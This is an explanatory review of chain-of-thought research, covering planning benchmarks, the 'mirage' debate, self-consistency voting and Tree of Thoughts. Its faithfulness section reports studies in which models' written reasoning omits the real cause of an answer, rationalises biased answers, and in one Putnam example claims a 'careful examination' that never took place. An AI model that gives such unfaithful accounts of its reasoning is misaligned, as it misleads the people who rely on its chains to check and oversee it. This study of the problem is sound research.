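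The demonstrations in Corrêa and colleagues' prompt came from other kinds of planning problem, so Gemini can't have learned how to stack blocks from them. Its reasoning often followed the method that Stechly and colleagues had spelled out for GPT-4, which was to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild the stacks from there. Models trained to reason can evidently apply a general procedure to problems far beyond 20 blocks. The 2024 result is still good evidence that a few demonstrations did not give older models this ability. However, a large language model needs a cluster of specialised chips, while a planning program can solve some of these problems in seconds on one processor.

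### Is the reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought imitates patterns from the training data and breaks down when a problem differs even moderately from those patterns. Outsiders don't know exactly what large commercial models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own models on an artificial task.

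The task has two operations on short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. A problem applies two operations in a row, and the chain of thought shows the string after the first. For example, APPLE becomes NCCYR when the letters are shifted, and then CCYRN when the first letter moves to the end.

Models scored 100% on sequences of operations they had seen in training. One group trained on three of the four possible sequences, which included both operations in both positions. On the fourth sequence, moving the first letter twice, only 0.01% of its answers were correct. These models did the first step correctly and then seem to have followed a sequence they knew. Another group trained on the two operations in one order and was tested on the reverse order. All its answers were correct, but all its written steps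 were wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so a model could write out the familiar steps and still arrive at CCYRN.

The researchers also offer a theorem. If the loss, a measure of error, always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. This limits how badly a model can do when the two are similar. It does not show that a model must fail when they differ. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which the loss can't exceed anyway. For a sequence that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem predicts nothing and the argument rests on the experiments.

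In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that little can be learned about large models from one with about 600,000 parameters. The task also involves no ordinary language and leaves no room to try an approach, notice that it fails and switch to another, as reasoning models do. Goedecke adds that people also reason badly outside the fields they know.

In a revised version of the study, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about model size. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned two existing ones, with 8 and 14 billion, and saw similar trends. The other objections still apply, and the training data may also have been too narrow to support the conclusion. A model trained on only three sequences can learn each as a separate task, so the training does little to make it learn the operations as parts it can recombine. When examples of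 the missing sequence were added, making up about 0.015% of the data, the model learned it quickly.

Corrêa and colleagues ran a more conclusive test on current models, replacing every meaningful name in the planning problems with a random string so that a model could no longer rely on words like "truck" or "block". GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved problems to 152, so familiar wording clearly helped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, so it may have drawn on memory for those. On the four it never recognised, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the original names. Imitation of familiar text can't easily explain that result, even if models still do better with familiar wording.

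### Long proofs and direct answers

An experiment by Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) complicates the idea that writing out steps helps most on problems that need many steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, they built a collection of 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned one set of models to write the proof and then the verdict, and another to give only the verdict. They trained both sets on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones.

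The title describes the shape of a task: a "boule" is broad and shallow, with many different statements that mostly take few steps, while a "baguette" is narrow and deep. Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the two broad sets of statements, especially the larger models, but models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. The direct models led by as much as 50 percentage points on the deepest set, which concerned fitting pigeons into too few holes.

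The proof-writing models lost mainly because they often failed to finish proofs on deep problems, though they reasoned their way to fewer wrong verdicts overall. Tong and colleagues found a related weakness on a simpler task, in which a one-layer network had to determine whether one symbol came before another in a row. Doubling the network's width let it handle rows twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it listed the row first, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a longer list.

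This is consistent with the theorems about serial problems, because a question with a long proof can sometimes be answered without many sequential steps. In one of the narrow sets, a model can decide whether a statement is true just by checking whether one expression appears among several others, and a network can compare them all at once. The proofs also included the dead ends of a fixed search procedure, so the models were learning to write out a search they may not have needed.

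It is uncertain how far this applies to reasoning models. The models in the experiment copied fixed proofs and answered only true-or-false questions, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model find a method that works well for it. Models trained that way can produce long outputs correctly. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

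## Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

The written steps only partly show how the model reached its answer. In experiments, altering the steps often changes the answer, so they do affect the result. But a chain can leave out other things that affected the answer, and readers often miss mistakes in the text or can't tell which steps mattered. A readable chain therefore gives people something to check, but it is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than it looks.

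### Correct, influential and faithful chains

A chain of thought is correct if its steps are true and lead to the answer. Wei and colleagues checked this by reading LaMDA's chains by hand. A chain influences the answer if changing its steps would change the answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

A chain can have one of these properties without the others. A model that remembers the baker's problem from its training might write 24 − 15 + 8 = 17, which is correct, but it would have answered 17 without that step. If a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a professor favours option B, the remark might lead the model to write an argument for B, and the argument might then lead it to choose B. The steps in that case influence the answer, but if they never mention the professor, they are not a faithful account of how the model reached it.

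Some researchers define faithfulness more narrowly. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful on a question if its responses follow a consistent line of argument and if altering the reasoning changes its position. A chain that doesn't mention the professor could pass both tests.

### Biases that the chain leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They worded prompts to bias models towards particular answers. The answers shifted, but the chains gave other reasons and did not mention the bias. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the chains as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. The 2023 experiment showed that a plausible chain can omit the real cause of an answer, but it did not show how often this happens without a planted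 cue.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault in ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model usually answered no, now arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

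A reader who saw only one of these chains might find nothing wrong with it. But the same facts and rule answer both questions, so if they had determined the model's answer, swapping the places would have reversed it. Something else must have affected the answer, such as a tendency to say no to questions with this wording.

Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. A model that doesn't know the answer could also contradict itself by chance, so they counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and its errors had to go in that direction. The table shows the results for eight of the models they tested.

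| Model | Unfaithful pairs, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04 |

Reasoning models have the lowest rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that agrees with this. That comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint.

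Differences this small are hard to interpret. Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which is more than enough to account for rates below 1%. The 0.04% rate, or two pairs, also comes from a version of Claude that could use only 1,024 tokens for thinking and often declined to answer. With 64,000 tokens, it declined less often and was unfaithful slightly more often, sometimes inventing reasons for a yes or a no.

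A low rate doesn't show that the other chains are faithful either. The test detects only hidden influences that make the model contradict itself, so it would miss a bias that happened to favour the right answer.

The contradictions may also arise because changing the wording changes which facts the model recalls. In that case, the written steps could accurately show its reasoning from wrong information. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its argument, for example by giving a film different release dates. But across the eight models with enough cases, a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs kept the same facts and changed the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers could also detect part of the bias in a model's internal numbers before it began to reason.

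Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in chains that ended in correct answers. One problem from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its thinking mode, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works, but the chain contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labelled this step obviously invalid.

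Even so, chains contain useful information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. The explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

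### Putting mistakes into a chain

Researchers can test whether a chain influences the answer by altering the chain's steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish the solutions from both the original steps and an altered version. Each model did this on 100 problems for each of five kinds of change.

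| Change to the steps | Example | Average fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 |
| Different units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 8.6 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 40 + 5 = 4" | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | The solution skips to "Therefore, the answer is" | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant additions | Birth years in a problem about ages | 0.4 |

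The two versions differ only in the researchers' change, so if accuracy falls, the altered steps must have affected the answers. In one problem, Mark has 56 buttons and gives half away. When the supplied steps said he had 54, GPT-4o-mini halved that number and answered 27 instead of 28. Wrong calculations in the steps lowered its accuracy from 98% to 73%. The accuracy of Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, fell from 80% to 22%.

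If accuracy stays the same, we can't conclude that the model ignored the steps. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with the original steps and 98% with wrong calculations in them. In one case the steps included 40 − 7 = 89, and the model called this a typo, corrected it and solved the problem, so it had clearly read them. Some of the mistakes were also obvious, so strong models may have caught them more easily than they would catch their own subtler ones.

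The five rows aren't directly comparable, because changing the units or adding irrelevant remarks leaves the mathematics valid. Some questions also didn't specify a unit, so a model might lose credit for a correct answer in seconds. The wrong calculations are the clearest test.

These steps came from GSM8K's own solutions, and a model might treat steps it wrote itself differently. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore altered steps that Qwen3-4B had written itself. The model had to connect two to six facts about invented words, so the researchers knew which answer should follow from each altered step. When they edited the text of a step, the model switched to that answer 88.2% of the time.

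Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then left the text alone and replaced the network's internal numbers at that step with numbers from a run in which the step was different. The answer switched as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the new numbers in a random place. They conclude that editing text overstates how far a model relies on its steps. But part of the gap between the two methods may come from the second method itself, because the answer switched only 83% of the time even when they used it on the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model needed.

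Reliance on the steps also varied between models. With Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, replacing the internal numbers worked 68.4% of the time on trails of two facts but 29.7% on trails of six. The model still wrote out the steps for the longer problems, but its answers depended on them much less.

### Which steps mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step matters without editing any steps. They stopped a chain after every step, had the model continue 50 times, and calculated the share of continuations that reached the original answer. A step that sharply raises this share did much to determine the answer.

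In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, first in the problem's setup and later in a point's coordinates. Only the second remark affected the chance of reaching the final answer. It led the model to a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, although the two remarks look equally important. Language models that Du and colleagues used as judges also struggled to pick out the important steps from the text.

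The study also found that 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began its response, which seems too strong. Each of the 50 continuations still included the rest of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model could reliably work out the answer, not that it already had it.

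### Can people find the mistakes?

An unfaithful chain can still give readers a reason to reject an answer, but only if they notice a mistake in it. Arcuschin and colleagues consider chains more useful for this than for certifying that an answer is right.

Lim, Shin and Hong tested this with 50 people recruited in university classes (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026). GPT-5 wrote solutions in six formats, and the researchers put a single error into some of the solutions. The table covers the five formats designed to set out reasoning. A false alarm means a reader reported an error in a correct solution.

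| Format | Errors located, % | False alarms, % | Preferred overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| General template, then solution | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |
| Few-shot chain with a vote count | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |

Readers did best at both tasks with the plain zero-shot chain, although the plan was the favorite of only two more people. This somewhat supports choosing the simpler method when people will check the output. But each participant checked only one solution in each format, so a few people could account for the difference in false alarms. The last row is also a plain chain, apart from the vote count, yet readers located far fewer of its errors, so the wording of a chain or the position of the error may matter as much as the format.

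Readers can miss more of a chain's mistakes when it is made easier to follow. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models highlight the facts in a question and the places in the chain that used them. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each response. With highlights, the students were about 25% faster and recognised 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without. But they also accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 28% without. On these figures, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time.

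Readers also find it harder to notice a missing step than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one chain each about a moral situation in a picture. Participants reported an error in 69% of chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Their trust in the model closely followed their agreement with its verdict. A hidden bias should be even harder to spot, because the chain's argument may have no gap.

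Chains seem to help readers a little in judging answers to problems they can't solve themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam, and half the answers were wrong. With the answer alone, participants accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With DeepSeek R1's full chain, they accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. In these figures, only the acceptance of right answers rose, although the researchers conclude that chains persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

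Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer were better at catching mistakes, accepting 46.9% of wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain. Users of commercial reasoning models may not see the full chain. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. In their study, participants who read summaries judged 56.2% of answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for those who read the full chain and 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

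## What does self-consistency gain by sampling many chains?

Self-consistency samples several chains and returns the most common answer, so it helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts where the model keeps making the same mistake. With 40 chains per question, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Reasoning models still benefit on difficult mathematics, but the extra points are expensive, and using one answer from a stronger model is sometimes cheaper.

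### Counting the answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method as a replacement for greedy decoding. The prompt is the same as for an ordinary chain of thought, and the procedure is:

1. Sample k chains at a temperature above zero, so that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each chain.
3. Discard the steps.
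4. Return the most frequent answer.

If the chains give the answers a₁ to aₖ, the method returns the answer a that maximises

Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where the sum runs over the k chains, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not.

The count estimates how likely the model is to reach each answer by any route. In terms of probability,

P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question)

where the sum runs over every reasoning path r. Nobody can list all the paths, but a sample of them shows roughly which answer has the largest total.

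Suppose a model's most probable chain for the baker's problem, at 30%, leaves out the last batch and reaches 9. Two other chains, at 25% and 20%, both reach 17. One subtracts the rolls sold before adding the last batch, and the other adds the batch first. A method that follows only the most probable chain returns 9, but adding the probabilities of chains with the same answer gives 45% for 17 and 30% for 9. Real chains have far smaller probabilities, but the principle is the same.

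Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length. PaLM 540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% with an unweighted vote. The scores were close because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains.

### When is the majority right?

Take a yes-or-no question and five independent chains, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

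10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each chain has only a 40% chance, the same sum gives 32%. More chains push both results further from the starting point.

| Chains | Majority right, if each chain is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each chain is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If 40% of chains reach the right answer, 17, and the rest are split among six wrong numbers at 10% each, 17 will almost certainly win a large vote. But if 45% of chains make the same mistake and answer 9, while 40% still reach 17, 9 will win.

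The table's figures also hold only if the model is equally reliable on every question. In practice, all the chains come from the same network and prompt, so they often get the same questions wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but a majority vote of five chains is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second. The average drops to 58%, whereas it would have risen to 68% if every question had been equally hard.

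### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of Codex. For the arithmetic problems, they used the same demonstrations as Wei and colleagues. They sampled 40 chains per question, averaged the results over ten runs and compared them with one greedy chain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one chain and, after the arrow, with 40.

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | AQuA | StrategyQA |
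|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 15.0 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

Self-consistency raised every score in the table. On GSM8K, the gain was largest for the models that already solved more than half of the problems. LaMDA gained over ten points even though most of its chains were wrong. This is possible because wrong answers to a word problem can differ from each other, so the correct answer can still be the most common.

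The gain depends on variety among the chains. When the researchers shuffled the order of the demonstrations 40 times, decoded greedily each time and took a vote, LaMDA reached only 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% from sampling. Voting also worked without demonstrations. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", it raised PaLM 540B from 43.0% to 69.2%, a bigger gain than with demonstrations.

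Self-consistency also reversed some of the losses that a chain of thought can cause. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 540B scored 84.8% with direct prompting, 79.1% with one chain and 86.3% with a vote across many chains. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because the direct prompt had only one attempt.

### How many chains are enough?

Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains, which they say realise most of the gain. Their results for UL2 support this on one test but not on another. On AQuA the model scored 19.7% with one sampled chain, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. On MultiArith, the same numbers of chains gave 9.5%, 11.3%, 12.3% and 15.0%, so half of the improvement came after the tenth chain. (One sampled chain did worse than one greedy chain on both tests, so the first few votes partly make up for the randomness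 that sampling adds.)

A logarithm describes this pattern better than a fixed cut-off. In *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad problems that come with several images, scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of chains doubled, up to 16. Going from 8 chains to 16 therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 2, but takes eight extra chains instead of one.

### Questions on which voting does harm

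On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models without built-in reasoning answer each science question in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses.

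Those percentages count every loss, however small, and mathematically, voting should produce many losses for a model that gets only a third of the questions right. The average matters more to someone who needs answers to the whole set. But Qwen's average gain is doubtful, because the model scored 31.8% with or without voting on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the findings.

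Larger models show the same pattern on questions they rarely solve. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy by 9 points on a group of GPQA questions that the model answered correctly about 13% of the time.

Agreement among the chains could help decide in advance which questions to vote on, but it doesn't always track accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it did so closely on GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond it was much less reliable. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

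### Stopping when the votes agree

If the first few chains all give the same answer, the rest will rarely change the result. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which samples one chain at a time and stops once the leading answer seems unlikely to change. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the stopping rule using v₁ and v₂, the votes for the two leading answers, and θ, the leader's true share of the votes between them. If every value of θ is equally likely before sampling, θ has the distribution Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) after the votes are counted. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is greater than one half passes a threshold.

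With a 95% threshold, three matching answers are not enough because they give a probability of 93.8%. Four matching answers give 96.9%, so the program stops. If one early chain disagrees, the program has to continue until the score is six to one, which gives 96.5%.

According to Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, this rule used as little as one-eighth of the samples and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Other rules look for different signs of agreement:

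- *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) samples in small batches and stops when every answer in the latest batch is the same.
- *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* alternates chains written in ordinary language with chains written as programs, and treats a match between the two kinds as a strong reason to stop.
- Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, also take the model's confidence into account. Across five tests, they cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote.

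These rules save money but can't correct a mistake the chains share, because four matching wrong answers stop the sampling just as four right ones do. They can also make the user wait longer. Adaptive-Consistency has to wait for each chain to finish before deciding whether to start another, whereas 40 chains run at the same time take only as long as the longest one.

### Answers that a program can't count

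A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Essays and code are harder to vote on because two good responses are rarely identical. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) proposes putting all the responses into one prompt and asking the model to choose the one most consistent with the others. This extends the method to free-form text, but the choice depends on the model's judgement and requires another model call.

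For code, running the program is usually better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave 100 programming tasks to five low-cost reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task came with a few public examples of correct input and output, and hidden tests decided whether a solution was right. One attempt per task produced 419 correct programs out of 500. The researchers then had each model write three candidates and compared ways of choosing among them:

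| Way of choosing | Correct programs out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The model judges the candidates | 376 |
| The model judges, but a failed judgement returns the first candidate | 437 |
| The candidate that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Having the model choose a program did worse than a single attempt, mainly because the model often returned no usable choice. A simple fallback fixed much of that. Choosing by running the programs on the examples did better still and cost less. It came close to the limit of 457 out of 500, the number of candidate sets that contained a correct program.

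In mathematics, having a model judge the answers was little better than voting. With the same three answers to choose from, judging produced 186 correct results and voting 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting also cost 12% to 21% less.

### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Newer models also gain from sampling many chains, but they have fewer errors left to remove. Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 chains, using about 15 times the tokens. That cut its error rate by four-fifths, which might matter to someone who needs very few mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used about 20 times the tokens to gain 0.4 points, or one more correct answer out of 250, on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Loo used a second model to pick the answer instead of counting votes, and chose tests that were nearly too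 easy to show any gain.

Self-consistency can gain more on harder problems. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.6% with one chain and 86.7% with a vote over 512 chains on BRUMO25, a university-run mathematics competition.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning itself makes voting less useful. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off, which allowed a comparison using the same weights. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. When Qwen3-8B gave two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. This should make voting less effective, because matching wrong answers can outvote the right one.

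But reasoning also left fewer problems where the model was usually wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models, voting over eight chains raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that did not. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors that a single chain made.

Giving confident chains more weight in the vote also did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted vote gave a different answer than the plain vote only 1.5% of the time.

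Whether voting is worth its cost depends on the accuracy and price of other models. On the 60 mathematics problems that Yang and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt and 50 with a vote among three attempts, which cost $0.144 per problem at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with one attempt at $0.103 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the vote cost $0.072 per problem, which was cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 but still less accurate.

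### A longer chain or more votes?

A developer could instead spend the extra tokens on one long chain. Two studies from 2025 compared the two approaches at the same token budget and reached opposite conclusions.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened chains by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its reasoning. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, then fell to 70.3% as its chains approached 16,000 tokens. Using a similar number of tokens for separate chains and a vote instead raised its accuracy by about 10 points.

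*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compares successive attempts, each revising the last, with a vote over the same number of separate attempts. Revision won in 43 of 45 comparisons. The biggest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones.

Both set-ups seem to have handicapped the method that lost. Ghosal and colleagues forced their models to continue after they had finished, and tested none with more than 8 billion parameters. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which probably cut many of them short. In Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, a Qwen3-235B model averaged about 4,500 tokens per attempt on similar problems. A separate attempt that is cut off adds no useful vote, while a revision can continue from where the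 last attempt stopped.

Agarwal and colleagues let chains run much longer for most of the eight models they tested. They recommend a vote over many chains when plenty of compute is available. When compute is limited, they recommend a single chain for some reasoning models and, for the other models, starting several chains and using the answer from whichever finishes first. Longer chains were not consistently better. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with its longer chains and 22% with its shorter ones, but DeepSeek R1 did better with shorter chains on both easy and hard problems.

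Revision also did no better than voting in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), where none of seven methods beat repeated sampling with equal compute. It seems most reasonable to let each chain reach its natural end, then use the remaining compute to sample more chains.

Voting cannot replace a chain of thought when a task's steps must be done in order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on a long task in which each step builds on the last. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered each turn many times without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have taken. Voting on these answers helped slightly, but accuracy stayed far below that of a single written chain. This fits the theorems about serial problems, because a vote over direct answers never feeds an intermediate result back into the model. Voting also adds little when a model almost never finds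 the right answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more samples, and argues for putting more computation into each answer.

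## When does Tree of Thoughts beat a single chain?

Tree of Thoughts beats a single chain on puzzles where a bad early choice can rule out every solution, as long as the model can suggest good steps and tell which are worth pursuing. In 2023 it raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. It adds little on ordinary questions and can worsen small models' results. Reasoning models have since reached similar scores on this kind of puzzle without it, because they can drop a failed attempt and start another within one chain.

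### Four design choices

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes its central idea from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who began studying problem solving as a search through a tree in the 1950s. Each point in the tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. A chain of thought follows one path down the tree, while Tree of Thoughts explores several. An ordinary program calls the model, records its suggestions and decides where to search next.

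The builder has to decide how much text counts as one step, or "thought". A single token is too little to judge, and a whole book is too much to write well in one go. The builder also chooses how the model generates candidates. The model can answer the same prompt several times, which gives enough variety when each thought is a paragraph. When each thought is a word or a line, the model can list several in one response, which avoids duplicates.

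The model then rates the partial solutions, either separately or by comparing them and voting for the best. Voting suits qualities such as coherence that are hard to score in isolation. The remaining choice is the search order. Breadth-first search extends every surviving partial solution by one step and keeps the best b results. Depth-first search follows the most promising path until it is complete or looks hopeless, then goes back a step and tries the next branch.

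Yao and colleagues made these choices differently for each of their three tasks:

| Choice | Game of 24 | 5 × 5 crosswords | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | An equation | A word for one clue | A plan for the passage |
| Candidates | Listed in one response | Listed, with five requests | Five separate samples |
| Rating | "Sure", "maybe" or "impossible" | Whether the remaining clues still fit | A vote |
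| Search | Breadth-first, keeping five | Depth-first, up to 100 steps | Breadth-first, keeping one |

### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

In Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and any of the four basic operations. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution takes these steps:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

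The arithmetic is easy, but there are 48 possible first equations (12 ordered pairs of numbers and four operations), and many make it impossible to reach 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13, for example, leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A model that writes this equation in an ordinary chain will fail unless it goes back.

With Tree of Thoughts, the model first lists several possible equations and the numbers each would leave. It then rates each candidate three times, using quick trial calculations and rough judgements of size. It can rate 5, 5 and 14 as "sure" because they add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 as "impossible" because they are too small. The program keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process.

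At this breadth, the model makes 11 calls to propose steps, one for the first step and five each for the second and third. If each call produced eight candidates, there would be 88 candidates and 264 ratings. Most of the model's responses therefore rate steps rather than propose them.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, chosen by how long people take to solve them.

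| Method | Puzzles solved, % |
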